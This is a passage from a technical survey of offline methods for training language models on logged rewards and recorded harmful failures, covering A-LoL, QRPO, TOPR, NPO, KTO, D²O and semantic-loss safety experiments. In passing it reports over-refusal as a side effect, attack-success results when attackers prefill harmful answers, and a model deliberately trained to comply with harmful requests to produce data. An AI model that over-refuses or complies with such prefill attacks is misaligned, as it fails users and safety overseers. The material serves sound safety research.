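Reward weighting has a simple justification that explains why it doesn't need propensities. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, start from the reweighting formula and use the fact that u ≥ 1 + ln u for any positive u:

E_π[r] = E_μ[(π/μ)·r] ≥ E_μ[r·(1 + ln(π/μ))] = E_μ[r·ln π] + a constant.

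The old model's probabilities end up in the constant, so the trainer can ignore them. The two sides are equal when π = μ. Given enough data, any model that raises the right-hand side above its starting value therefore has a higher average reward than the old model. On the toy prompt with scores of 1 and 0, a perfect fit raises the average reward from 0.80 to 1 and the bound from 0.80 to 0.98. The bound is loose when the new model differs a lot from the old one.

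Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on question answering with an 8-billion-parameter model. The model attempted each question three times in a three-turn conversation, and GPT-4o scored the conversations. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the untrained model answered 38% correctly when asked to show its reasoning. Accuracy was 70% with fine-tuning on the best attempts and 79% with reward weighting. GPT-4o's rating of the answers' accuracy rose only from 7.3 to 8.0 out of 10, so part of the gain may have come from giving answers in a form that the checker could match.

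Without the written reasoning, fine-tuning on the best attempts did slightly better on ARC, at 80% against 77%. On MMLU, a broader exam, the overall GPT-4o score, which was the reward that training was supposed to increase, fell from 5.87 to 5.59 with reward weighting. Weighting by reward avoids the need for a cut-off for good responses, but these results don't show a consistent advantage over filtering.

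Mukherjee and colleagues also tried subtracting each prompt's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. This usually worked a little better, but it gives below-average responses negative weights, so it belongs with the explicit penalties in the next section.

The exponential weight e^A is positive for every record, including failures. In the code experiments described in the first section, Wu and colleagues found that the best weighting depended on the model. Their half-billion-parameter model solved 0.06% of interview-level problems at the first attempt before training, 2.15% after training with exponential weights, and 0.59% with signed ones. A failed human program was probably still better than what such a weak model wrote, so imitating it may have helped. On competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model did better with signed weights (2.67%) than with exponential ones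 (2.38%). Ordinary fine-tuning left it at 1.38%, slightly below where it started, but gave the best results on introductory problems. A harmful answer is rarely as useful to imitate as a nearly correct program, so there is less reason to give it a positive weight.

### A-LoL: keeping what beats the model's own average

Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, developed an early advantage-weighted method for language models, called A-LoL. It treats the whole response as one action with one reward, so the developer needs no scores for individual tokens. It works like this:

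1. Start from a reference model already fine-tuned on similar data.
2. Sample one response to each of a small set of prompts, score them, and train a small add-on network to predict the reference model's expected reward V(x).
3. Compute A = r − V(x) for every stored response, and discard those where A is negative.
4. Train on the rest with weight A · clip(π/π_ref, 0.1, 1.9), drawing records with large advantages more often.

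The main test used 143,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each, people had marked the better of two responses from a much larger model. The A-LoL runs never trained on the worse responses, which are the nearest equivalent to recorded failures. They also dropped about 46,000 of the better responses because their advantages were negative.

A separate reward model scored the results on test conversations. "Harmless" covers the conversations in which users tried to provoke harmful answers.

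| Training | Harmless | All conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 54.8 | 44.7 |
| More imitation of the better responses | 60.7 | 51.9 |
| Reward weighting | 62.4 | 54.8 |
| A-LoL without the π/π_ref factor | 63.8 | 56.4 |
| A-LoL | 64.3 | 57.3 |
| A-LoL with a separate factor for each token | 64.4 | 57.6 |
| DPO, using both responses | 60.9 | 58.6 |

DPO had the highest overall average and much longer responses, but it scored lower on the harmless set. Human judges compared some of the outputs with the better response in the dataset and found the per-token version of A-LoL safer in 63% of 49 cases and less safe in 14%. They found DPO safer in 54% of 43 cases and less safe in 30%. These small samples give no sign that ignoring the worse responses made the model less safe.

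Worse responses did play an indirect part, because Baheti and colleagues scored the data with an existing reward model that had learned from human comparisons of better and worse responses. Every conversation also had a preferred response to imitate, which a log of incidents usually lacks.

The preferred responses were not always good. Of the 50 with the lowest advantages, 26 were unsafe, containing offensive statements or malicious advice. "Preferred" meant only that a response was better than the alternative, so a developer who selected responses by that label would have trained the model on unsafe text. A-LoL's second filter removed these examples.

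The factor π/π_ref doesn't correct for the real logging policy, as a true importance ratio would, because a model other than π_ref wrote the responses. When the ratio was computed over whole responses, 89% of the ratios fell outside the clipping range, so the clipped factor was usually 0.1 or 1.9. With a separate ratio for each token, only 24% fell outside the range. Training without clipping broke down completely, as we might expect given how quickly token ratios compound over long responses.

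A second experiment used 87,000 Reddit replies that users had voted down. The reward was the sum of five automatic scores, including one for safety. The per-token version of A-LoL scored 3.18 out of 5 when trained on these replies, compared with 3.28 when trained on popular ones, and the safety scores were about equal. It discarded 48% of the unpopular replies and 36% of the popular ones. A log of poorly rated responses can therefore contain many usable ones, though unpopular Reddit replies are very different from dangerous instructions.

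A-LoL also generates some text. Baheti and colleagues sampled responses to 280 prompts to fit V(x), then sampled more responses during training to choose the best version of the model. A log with rewards for the reference model's own responses could replace the samples used to fit V(x), but developers would need another way to choose the best version.

### Quantile rewards

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use absolute rewards in a different way, by giving each response a target probability. As the previous section explained, the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β). Dividing by the total, Z(x), to make the probabilities add up to one gives

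β · ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − β · ln Z(x).

The right-hand side could serve as a target for a single response if Z(x) were known, but Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Estimating it by sampling is often impractical. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that it would take about 10⁴⁰ samples with β = 0.1 and normally distributed rewards. DPO avoids the problem by comparing two responses to the same prompt, which cancels Z(x).

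Their method, QRPO, replaces the reward with a rank q, the share of the reference model's responses to that prompt that score no higher. If there are no ties, these ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. The loss for each record is

(q − β · ln Z − β · ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))².

With β = 0.1, the target probability is 10 times the reference probability for a top-ranked response and about 1/2,200 of it for a bottom-ranked one. Responses ranked below about 0.77 become less likely. QRPO therefore lowers the probability of a failure, but only until that probability reaches its target.

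Finding the ranks requires a few scored responses from the reference model for each prompt. Matrenok and colleagues generated between 1 and 20 before training, but they could also come from a log that has several of the reference model's responses to each prompt. Plain safe-or-harmful labels produce many ties, so they require a different formula for Z.

On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average from 20.9% to 32.7%, and DPO raised it to 30.2%. Fine-tuning only on correct solutions lowered the average to 18.8%.

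Imitation also did badly when the stored answers were worse than the model's own. Matrenok and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a chat dataset, and its length-adjusted win rate on a standard chat benchmark fell from 18.1% to 9.8%. When they used answers from a stronger model instead, the win rate rose to 23.0%. Logs from an older model may pose the same problem, since even its accepted responses may be worse than what the current model writes.

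A-LoL and QRPO score a response relative to others for the same prompt, which can be dangerous when the reference model nearly always fails. Suppose labellers score full instructions for a weapon at −1 and partial instructions at −0.5, and the expected reward for the prompt is −0.9. The partial instructions have an advantage of +0.4, the same as S in the toy example, so A-LoL would train the model to imitate them. QRPO would give them a rank near 1 and might make them up to ten times as likely. A developer can prevent this by excluding responses labelled harmful from any update that would make them more likely, whatever their relative scores.

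### Predicting the reward of each choice

The *direct method*, introduced in the section on evaluation as a way to estimate a harm rate, can also train a policy. The developer fits a predictor to the rewards of the recorded choices, then has the system pick the option with the highest predicted reward. With this method, a failure contributes information because it lowers the predicted reward for that choice.

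Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, tested this on a small language model that chooses from a list. The model gives each option a probability p, which serves as both its preference for the option and its prediction that the option is right. For each record, the loss is (r − p)², where p is the probability of the chosen option and r is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If an option is right with probability P, the expected loss is

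P(1 − p)² + (1 − P)p²,

which is smallest at p = P. The old model's probability of choosing the option doesn't appear in the formula. It affects only how many records each option gets, so a flexible enough model needs no propensity weights as long as every option has some chance of being chosen.

The main experiment used Banking77, a dataset of customer messages to a bank. For each message, the model chose among ten possible intents. The log recorded one choice per message and whether it was right. The logged choices were right 74% of the time. The table shows accuracy after training on 5,000 records. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

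| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.063 |
| Right choices only | 90.5% | 0.078 |
| Right and wrong choices | 93.1% | 0.025 |
| The correct answer to every message | 94.6% | 0.022 |

Using the wrong choices added 2.6 percentage points, even though a wrong choice rules out only one of ten options while a right one reveals the answer. Yuan attributes this to the right choices coming mostly from messages the model already handled well. Training on the correct answers to just 1,800 unselected messages reached 92.4% accuracy, higher than training on 3,342 right choices.

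The difference in confidence may matter more for safety, because a filter that passes uncertain cases to a person depends on the model being accurate when it is confident. When the model acted only on answers it was at least 95% sure of, the version trained on right choices was wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the version trained on both, although the latter answered fewer questions.

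Failures were even more useful when the old model was wrong more often than right. On a dataset of messages labelled with emotions, where 53% of recorded choices were wrong, training on only the right choices gave 61.5% accuracy, while training on both right and wrong choices gave 82.7%. With only 500 Banking77 records, adding the wrong choices made no clear difference.

Propensity weights gave no benefit on Banking77, as the theory predicts for a log with full coverage. Yuan didn't test a doubly robust method or a log from a model other than the one being trained, so weights could still help elsewhere.

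Using the same score as a reward can cause serious harm. Giving a wrong option a low probability is a good forecast and earns a high score, so reinforcement learning makes that option more likely. In one of Yuan's runs, accuracy on questions with an ordered scale of answers fell from 63.6% to 11.1%.

Yuan also tested wrong feedback by flipping a known share f of the outcomes. The model then learns to predict f + (1 − 2f)P instead of P, and the correction is

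P = (p − f)/(1 − 2f).

When 20% of outcomes are flipped, the correction changes a prediction of 0.74 to 0.90, and it reduced the calibration error at that rate from 0.164 to 0.051. It also magnifies any other error in p by 1/(1 − 2f), which is 2.5 when f is 0.3. Training for too long caused a bigger problem because the model memorised the flipped outcomes. At a flip rate of 30%, its accuracy eventually fell to 73.4%, below that of the untrained model. Yuan avoided this by stopping training when predictions on a held-out part of the log were best.

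Safety labels usually have unequal error rates for harmful and safe responses. The judge described earlier flags 90% of harmful responses and 2% of safe ones, so the chance of a flag is 0.02 + 0.88 × the chance of harm. If a classifier trained on its labels predicts a 2.9% chance of a flag, the corrected chance of harm is (0.029 − 0.02)/0.88, or about 1%. The developer needs a carefully checked sample to estimate these two rates.

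These are small experiments. Yuan simulated the feedback from existing labels, and compared an average of three training runs with a single run on right choices only. One of the ten Banking77 options, "other", was always wrong, so the model could improve just by learning from the wrong choices to avoid it. The emotion data had no such option and showed a larger gain, so this can't fully explain the results.

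The larger limitation is that the model only chose from a list. A developer could use the same method to train a content filter, or to choose between a bare refusal and a refusal with safe help. For free-form text, finding the response with the highest predicted reward means generating candidates. This search also favours responses that the predictor overrates, which may be unlike anything in the log.

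### A replay experiment with no gain

In *FAER*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a model by training it on its own saved responses, but found no measurable benefit. They saved a 1.7-billion-parameter model's solutions to 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and selected 32 of them. They fine-tuned the model on those 32 and tested it on 256 other problems, with three runs for each rule used to select the solutions.

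| Selection rule | Correct among the 32 | Test accuracy | Change from 80.1%, with 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67% | 77.9% | −2.2 (−5.6 to +1.3) |
| Favouring the requested format | 88% | 76.8% | −3.3 (−6.8 to +0.1) |
| Format combined with confidence scores | 83% | 79.6% | −0.5 (−3.5 to +2.5) |

All the averages were below the untouched model's 80.1%, but the interval for every difference includes zero. The test could reliably detect only changes of about 5 or 6 points, so it can't show whether training did slight harm or had no effect.

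The selection rules didn't use correctness, so each set of 32 solutions the model imitated included between 4 and 11 wrong ones. We should expect little improvement from a model copying its own work without reward labels. Another experiment selected only correct solutions, but all three runs stopped early and Hu and colleagues never tested the resulting models. We can therefore learn little from the results about whether filtering by reward works.

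Hu and colleagues also didn't run a *positive control*, which here would have meant training on the dataset's own correct solutions to check whether the set-up could improve the model at all. Without one, they couldn't tell whether the saved solutions, the selection or the training caused the problem.

When the selection favoured responses in the requested format, training raised the share of answers ending in that format from 60% to as much as 90%, but accuracy did not improve. Similarly, a safety team that selected responses for opening with an apology might get a model that apologises and then answers anyway.

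### When discarding failures is safe

Discarding failures is reasonable when the log has plenty of accepted responses to the kinds of prompt that caused them. Those responses should be acceptable in themselves, not just better than an alternative, and at least as good as what the model already writes. Training only on these responses is stable, needs no propensities, and never trains the model on harmful text.

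Training only on good responses is a poor choice when most of the log is failures, when the failures cluster on prompts with no accepted response, or when another system relies on the model's confidence. An incident archive often has the first two problems. Its developer would then have to add good responses from elsewhere or use the failures directly.

Filtering also removes information about what makes an answer dangerous. Two logs with the same accepted responses produce the same model, even if the failures in one are rude remarks and those in the other are working instructions for a weapon. The accepted answers show the model how to discuss a dangerous topic, but not which added detail would make an answer harmful. Developers who train without the failures should still keep them, because they can use teacher forcing to check whether the new model is less likely to repeat them.

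## Lowering the probability of recorded failures

When most of a log is failures, it contains few good answers to imitate, so a developer may want to train the model to give each failure a lower probability. But a simple penalty keeps lowering that probability however small it gets, and the probability taken from one harmful answer may go to another.

### A penalty with no limit

The basic update in reinforcement learning is the *policy gradient*. For a record with reward r, it changes the model's weights in proportion to

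r · ∇ ln π(y|x),

where ∇ ln π(y|x) is the direction that raises the response's log-probability fastest. A reward of +1 makes the response more likely, and a reward of −1 makes it less likely. Repeating this update on a fixed log maximises

J = Σ_y μ(y|x) · r(y) · ln π(y|x).

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that J has no upper limit if the log contains failures. A failure contributes −μ · ln π, which grows without limit as π approaches zero. The contribution of a good response has a maximum because ln π can't rise above zero.

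In the toy example, each tenfold reduction in H1's probability adds 0.19 × ln 10, or about 0.44, to J, so J can grow without limit. If S and B both lost 40% of their probability to text outside the log, J would fall by only 0.41. In a real network, the same weights produce every response, so training can improve J while destroying the good answers. Le Roux and colleagues warn that the model eventually degenerates unless something stops the process.

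Sampling from the current model avoids this problem. The objective becomes the average reward, Σ_y π(y|x) · r(y), which always lies between −1 and 1. The push against H1 also fades as H1 becomes rare, as the first section showed. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains that multiplying each offline update by the importance ratio π/μ has the same effect on average. However, these ratios vary enormously for long responses.

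Penalties alone can fail in other ways. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) replaced rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure with rewards of 0 and −1. If the trainer doesn't subtract the average reward, successes have no effect and the model learns only from penalties. The Llama and Qwen models kept earning rewards close to −1 during training, and their performance on new problems declined.

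### Where the probability goes

As in the first section, we treat the model as four adjustable scores. One update of step size 1 against H1 lowers H1's score by 1 − π(H1) and raises every other response's score by that response's probability. The table shows this update for the original toy model and for a much less safe one.

| Model | S | B | H1 | H2 | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safe, before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 20% |
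| After one step | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 7% |
| Mostly unsafe, before training | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 90% |
| After one step | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 88% |
| After four steps | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 96% |

Of the remaining responses, the most likely one gains the most probability. The penalty therefore works well in the mostly safe model, where that response is S. In the mostly unsafe model, it is H2, another failure, which largely replaces H1. After four steps, H1 has nearly disappeared, but the model is more harmful than before.

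If the log also contained H2, updates against it would push its probability down, but no log holds every harmful response to a real prompt. A penalty on recorded failures is therefore safest for a model that already gives mostly good answers. A model that fails most of the time also needs examples of what to say instead.

### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

Le Roux and colleagues wanted to learn from failures in a fixed dataset without an unlimited penalty. REINFORCE is the name of the original policy-gradient method, and their version of it, TOPR, uses the gradient

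Σ_{r≥0} μ · r · ∇ ln π + Σ_{r<0} μ · min(π/μ, 1) · r · ∇ ln π.

Good responses get full weight however unlikely they have become, so the model can relearn a good response that it has almost stopped producing. Failures get a weight equal to the importance ratio, truncated to the range 0 to 1. When training has cut the probability of H1 from 0.19 to 0.019, each recorded copy of H1 counts a tenth as much as before.

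Le Roux and colleagues prove that this objective has an upper limit, and that the limit disappears if a failure's weight has any floor above zero. In the toy example, eliminating H1 completely now adds just 0.19 to the objective.

The cap at 1 is a drawback for safety. Suppose training makes H2 eight times as likely, as in the example from the evaluation section. Unbiased weighting would multiply the penalty on H2 by eight, but TOPR leaves the penalty at its original strength, even though H2 is the failure that most needs correcting.

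The opposite problem can arise with long responses because the ratio is a product over all tokens. In the earlier example of 1,000-token responses, a small change in the model reduced the typical ratio to 0.007. The penalty would then almost vanish, even though the model might still write close variants of the recorded failure.

Le Roux and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, the model they were about to train, to generate solutions to mathematics problems. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems from GSM8K and 32 to each of 7,500 from MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They scored correct solutions +1 and wrong ones −1, then trained the model on these data once, with no KL penalty.

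On GSM8K, the plain signed update helped at first, but by the end most of the model's output was unusable. PPO, a common method that ignores responses whose probability has changed too much, made little progress. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. Training on correct solutions alone was stable but produced a substantially less accurate model than TOPR did. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt.

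Some of this gain came from formatting. A solution counted as invalid if it lacked the phrase "The answer is". Of the four methods, only TOPR greatly reduced the number of invalid solutions.

Under the standard settings, where about a third of the data were failures, ordinary importance weighting was as accurate as the truncated version. Le Roux and colleagues then raised the share of failures to 60% and the limit on the size of each update (gradient clipping) from 1 to 100. After training with ordinary weighting, the model used bad reasoning in 31% of its solutions, compared with 12% before training, while TOPR still improved on the untrained model. They changed both settings together, so the test doesn't separate their effects. An archive of incidents would contain an even higher share of failures.

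### How heavily to weigh failures

Subtracting a baseline c from every reward changes the balance between successes and failures. If a share p of the records has a reward of +1 and the rest have −1, the effective share of positives is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)].

A baseline of −1 gives failures no weight. The usual baseline, the average reward, always gives an effective share of 50%. Le Roux and colleagues tested a range of baselines on two sets of 50,000 GSM8K solutions, one with 10% correct and one with 50%. For both sets, accuracy was highest at an effective share of 10–20% and dropped markedly above 50%. They found a similar optimum on MATH. For the toy log, where 80% of records are safe, an effective share of 20% requires a baseline of about 0.88.

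*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) describes a method called AsymRE, which moves the baseline in the opposite direction, lowering it so that successes count for more. According to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), when training also includes a KL penalty, lowering the baseline amounts to adding some imitation of the logging policy. This keeps the model close to responses the log covers, but if the log came from an unsafe model, those responses include its failures.

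The two findings probably differ because TOPR's penalty fades. If the penalty doesn't fade, giving failures more weight only strengthens a penalty that never stops. *BAPO* (2025) provides some support for this explanation, reporting that including more low-probability tokens from bad responses in the updates reduced performance and made the model's output lose variety faster.

A baseline can also prevent a problem from the previous section, where partial instructions for a weapon scored −0.5 against an expected −0.9 and so counted as an improvement. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes CoRPO, a rule that keeps the baseline at or above a minimum acceptable reward. With a minimum of 0, the partial instructions get an advantage of −0.5 instead of +0.4, so training makes them less likely.

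A 10–20% share of positives needs testing before it is used in safety training. A model can avoid every recorded failure by refusing everything, and weighting failures heavily may encourage that, whereas a model that declines to answer can't score well in mathematics. A program can also check mathematical answers almost perfectly, while most safety labels are less reliable. Le Roux and colleagues trained each model only on its own recent output. They left training on other models' logs to future work and expected it to cause numerical difficulties.

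### Losses that need no paired response

The remaining methods come from work on repetition, forgetting and user feedback. All of them can use a failure without a good response to the same prompt.

*Unlikelihood training* is the oldest. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, used it to stop models repeating themselves. For a token c that the model should avoid at step t, the loss is

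−ln(1 − π(c | x, y_<t)).

The unlikelihood loss can't fall below zero, and its downward push on a token's score equals the token's current probability, π, so the push shrinks as the token becomes less likely. The plain penalty's push is 1 − π, which grows instead. Welleck and colleagues applied the unlikelihood loss to tokens that had already appeared in the text, and added the ordinary loss for the correct next token.

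Applying the same formula to a whole harmful response doesn't work, because the probability of a long response is so small that the formula would have almost no effect. The trainer has to penalise individual tokens or use an average probability per token instead. Penalising every token also penalises harmless words, because a harmful answer consists mostly of ordinary language.

Limiting the push does not control where the probability goes. One unlikelihood step on the mostly unsafe toy model changes its probabilities to 0.06, 0.06, 0.36 and 0.52. H2 gains more than it did under the plain penalty.

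*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) handles whole responses better because it compares the model with a reference. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, derived it by removing the preferred response from DPO's loss:

(2/β) · ln(1 + (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^β).

Its gradient is the plain penalty multiplied by

2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β).

This multiplier starts at 1 and falls towards zero as the failure becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes the plain penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple classification model, the plain penalty moves the weights away from their starting point at a constant rate, while under NPO the distance grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps.

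They tested NPO on facts, using a Llama 2 model that had memorised the biographies of 200 invented authors. When they tried to make it forget 10% of the authors, the plain penalty quickly reduced its output to gibberish. Only NPO combined with ordinary training on the other authors achieved meaningful forgetting while keeping most of the model's ability. Giving that ordinary training more weight also improved the forgetting, up to a point.

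The successful models gave fluent but factually wrong answers to questions about the forgotten authors. That counts as success when the aim is forgetting, but a model that gives confident, wrong advice about drug doses is still harmful, though in a different way than before.

*KTO*, or Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people value gains and losses. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it for logs in which each response has only a good or bad label. Let r̂ = ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), let σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and let z be an estimate of the model's overall KL divergence from the reference. The losses are

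good response: λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r̂ − z)))  
failure: λ_U · σ(β(r̂ − z)),

where λ_D and λ_U are weights for the two kinds of record. Calculating z properly would require samples from the model. KTO instead matches each prompt with a stored response to a different prompt and averages r̂ over these mismatched pairs.

The table compares how strongly each method penalises a recorded failure as its probability changes, relative to the start of training. It assumes that the reference model produced the log, with z = 0 and β = 0.1. A billionfold change in the probability of a 200-token response takes a change of only about 10% in the probability of each token.

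| Method | A billion times rarer | A thousand times rarer | Unchanged | A billion times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TOPR | 0.000000001 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| NPO | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.8 |
| KTO | 0.40 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.40 |

TOPR stops penalising a long failure almost as soon as the failure becomes less likely. NPO keeps lowering the failure's probability for much longer, which may help to suppress variants but also moves the model further from where it started. KTO's penalty weakens when the failure becomes either much less likely or much more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a response may be mislabelled if its label strongly conflicts with the model's probabilities, so ignoring it can be useful. In a safety log, however, such a response could be a genuine failure that training has made much more likely.

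The fading matters a great deal for KTO. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curved σ with a straight line, the model's score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 6.1.

KTO also works with logs that contain few good responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good responses and still got better results than with DPO on the full pairs. They normally choose λ_D and λ_U so that good responses have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of failures, but they suggest giving failures the greater total weight when the aim is to prevent toxicity. This may make the model worse at other tasks. When they halved λ_D on a general chat dataset, scores fell from 52.6 to 30.5 on BBH and from 53.5 to 47.0 on GSM8K.

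### Tests on harmful responses

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) directly tested learning from failures in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*. They trained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions with good answers, plus up to 1,000 harmful responses to toxic prompts, but no safe responses to those prompts. They penalised the harmful responses with either an unlikelihood loss or a new *semantic loss*.

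The semantic loss uses the vector that a model assigns to each token, which is similar for tokens with similar meanings. At each step it pushes the average vector of the model's predictions away from the vector of the harmful token:

−Σ_t ‖e(y_t) − Σ_v π(v | x, y_<t) · e(v)‖².

All the vectors have length 1, so each squared distance is at most 4 and the total push has a limit. The loss also discourages synonyms of the harmful tokens, which the unlikelihood loss treats like any other words.

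The next table shows how many of the 7-billion-parameter Llama model's replies to 518 toxic prompts were harmful. The last column is for a model that learned from safe responses to toxic prompts instead of harmful responses.

| Toxic prompts in training | Unlikelihood | Semantic loss | Safe responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 500 | 13 | 1 | 27 |
| 300 | 12 | 4 | 50 |
| 100 | 55 | 5 | 80 |

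These results suggest that a small number of recorded failures can be very informative, and more useful than the same number of safe answers. However, Lu and colleagues counted harmful replies with an automatic moderation tool, which would also classify a meaningless reply as safe.

Lu and colleagues tested ordinary ability on 805 general prompts and had a judge model compare each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. The judge preferred the Llama model's answers 56.1% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 54.5% with the unlikelihood loss and 57.4% with the semantic loss. With KTO, the figure was 35.5%, and the model was much less safe than with the other two penalties. They attribute KTO's poor answers to its reference model, an untuned base model that was easy to outperform. KTO might do better when it starts from a capable chatbot.

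Leaving refusals out of the data did not stop the models from refusing too often. As they became safer, they refused more of the harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. At any level of safety, they refused about as often as models trained on safe responses.

Lu and colleagues tried to correct this by adding 3,335 harmless prompts containing such words, with answers from another model. The trained model became less safe, and when they increased the penalty to compensate, it began to reply in languages other than English. They blame the machine-written answers. Another possible cause, suggested by the toy example, is the stronger penalty, which moves more probability away from the recorded failures without specifying where it should go.

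Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, tried to fill this gap with the model's own responses. Their method, *distributional dispreference optimisation* (D²O), uses human labels only for failures. It compares each failure y_l with K responses y_1, …, y_K that the model has generated for the same prompt:

−ln σ( (β/K) Σ_i ln(π(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)) − α ln(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

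The loss raises the average log-probability of the generated responses relative to that of the recorded failure, and this effect weakens once the gap is large. Averaging reduces the damage if a few of the generated responses are harmful.

Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 14,000 prompts from a safety dataset. Separate reward models scored harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better). The last column gives scores on the MMLU exam.

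| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | 38.6 |
| Imitating preferred responses | −0.35 | −12.18 | 33.2 |
| Plain penalty on failures | 1.21 | −12.01 | 38.6 |
| D²O without generated responses | −0.91 | −13.49 | – |
| DPO on pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 38.6 |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 38.7 |

Without the generated responses, D²O has essentially the same loss as NPO, so the fourth row is a safety test of NPO. This version, trained only on the failures, reduced harmfulness almost as much as DPO trained on both responses in each pair, but it had the lowest helpfulness score in the table.

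The plain penalty seems to have changed the model very little, perhaps because the training was gentle. The model trained with it scores close to the untrained model, and its 20% win rate against that model may mean that most comparisons were ties. These figures don't support Duan and colleagues' description of the plain penalty as an example of catastrophic forgetting.

D²O's human labels cover only failures, but its large gain also depended on reasonably good generated responses, which Duan and colleagues obtained by adding moral instructions to the prompts. Without the instructions, harmfulness was 1.09, barely better than with no training. The harmfulness scores come from a reward model trained on the same safety dataset, but two people who rated answers to 200 prompts also judged D²O the least harmful of the three models they compared.

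In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) combined NPO on harmful responses with training on refusals and ordinary instructions. They chose NPO because the plain penalty significantly damaged the model in their tests. They report substantially fewer successful attacks on models of 2 and 8 billion parameters, especially when the attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer for the model to continue.

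### Which methods generate text

A loss that needs no new responses can still depend on a dataset that somebody had to generate. The table separates the two.

| Method | New text needed by the loss | Text generated for the tests above |
|---|---|---|
| TOPR | None | 16 or 32 solutions per problem, from the starting model |
| Unlikelihood, token by token | None | Up to 1,000 harmful responses |
| Unlikelihood, whole sequence | A continuation of each prompt | Continuations during training |
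| Semantic loss | None | Up to 1,000 harmful responses |
| NPO | None | Invented biographies, and harmful responses from a jailbroken model |
| KTO | None | Up to 1,000 harmful responses in the safety test |
| D²O | Several responses per prompt | 11 responses per prompt, mostly before training |

Among the safety methods, only D²O has a loss that requires responses from the model being trained. When Duan and colleagues generated all of these responses before training, harmfulness was almost the same, at −4.21 instead of −4.27. A log that already holds several acceptable responses to each prompt could perhaps replace the generated responses.

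The harmful responses in the other safety tests were also newly generated. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on ordinary instructions, gave it toxic prompts and kept 1,000 of the harmful replies. Zhao and colleagues trained a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests. A developer with a log of real failures could skip generating new ones, but the logged failures might come from an older model and be less typical of the one in training.

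## Pairing a failure with a safe response

Training a model to make a recorded failure less likely does not determine what it will write instead. A developer can pair each failure with a safe response to the same prompt and train the model to prefer the safe one. The outcome depends heavily on the pairs, and training on some pairs makes a model less safe than it was before.

### Where the safe response comes from

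A training pair has a prompt x, a safe response y_w (the winner) and a recorded failure y_l (the loser). The prompt and the failure come from the log, but the safe response can come from several sources.

| Source of the safe response | New sampling | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An accepted response to the same prompt, from this log or an older one | None | Many failures have no accepted counterpart |
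| A person who edits the failure or writes a new answer | None | Someone has to read the failure, and a light edit leaves two very similar responses |
| A refusal template | None | Every prompt gets the same wording |
| Another model | Yes, before training | Its style may differ from the failure's |
| The model being trained, with an added safety instruction | Yes | It may fail on the prompt again |

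If the developer samples safe responses from another model, the training run doesn't have to generate any text. But that model can also produce harmful text when given a dangerous prompt, so the developer has to screen its answers.

### Deriving the loss

The usual way to train on pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets out its derivation as follows.

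1. Start from the goal of earning a high reward while staying near the reference model: maximise E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).
2. Define π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The goal then equals −β · KL(π‖π*) + β · ln Z(x). The second term doesn't depend on π, and KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π*.
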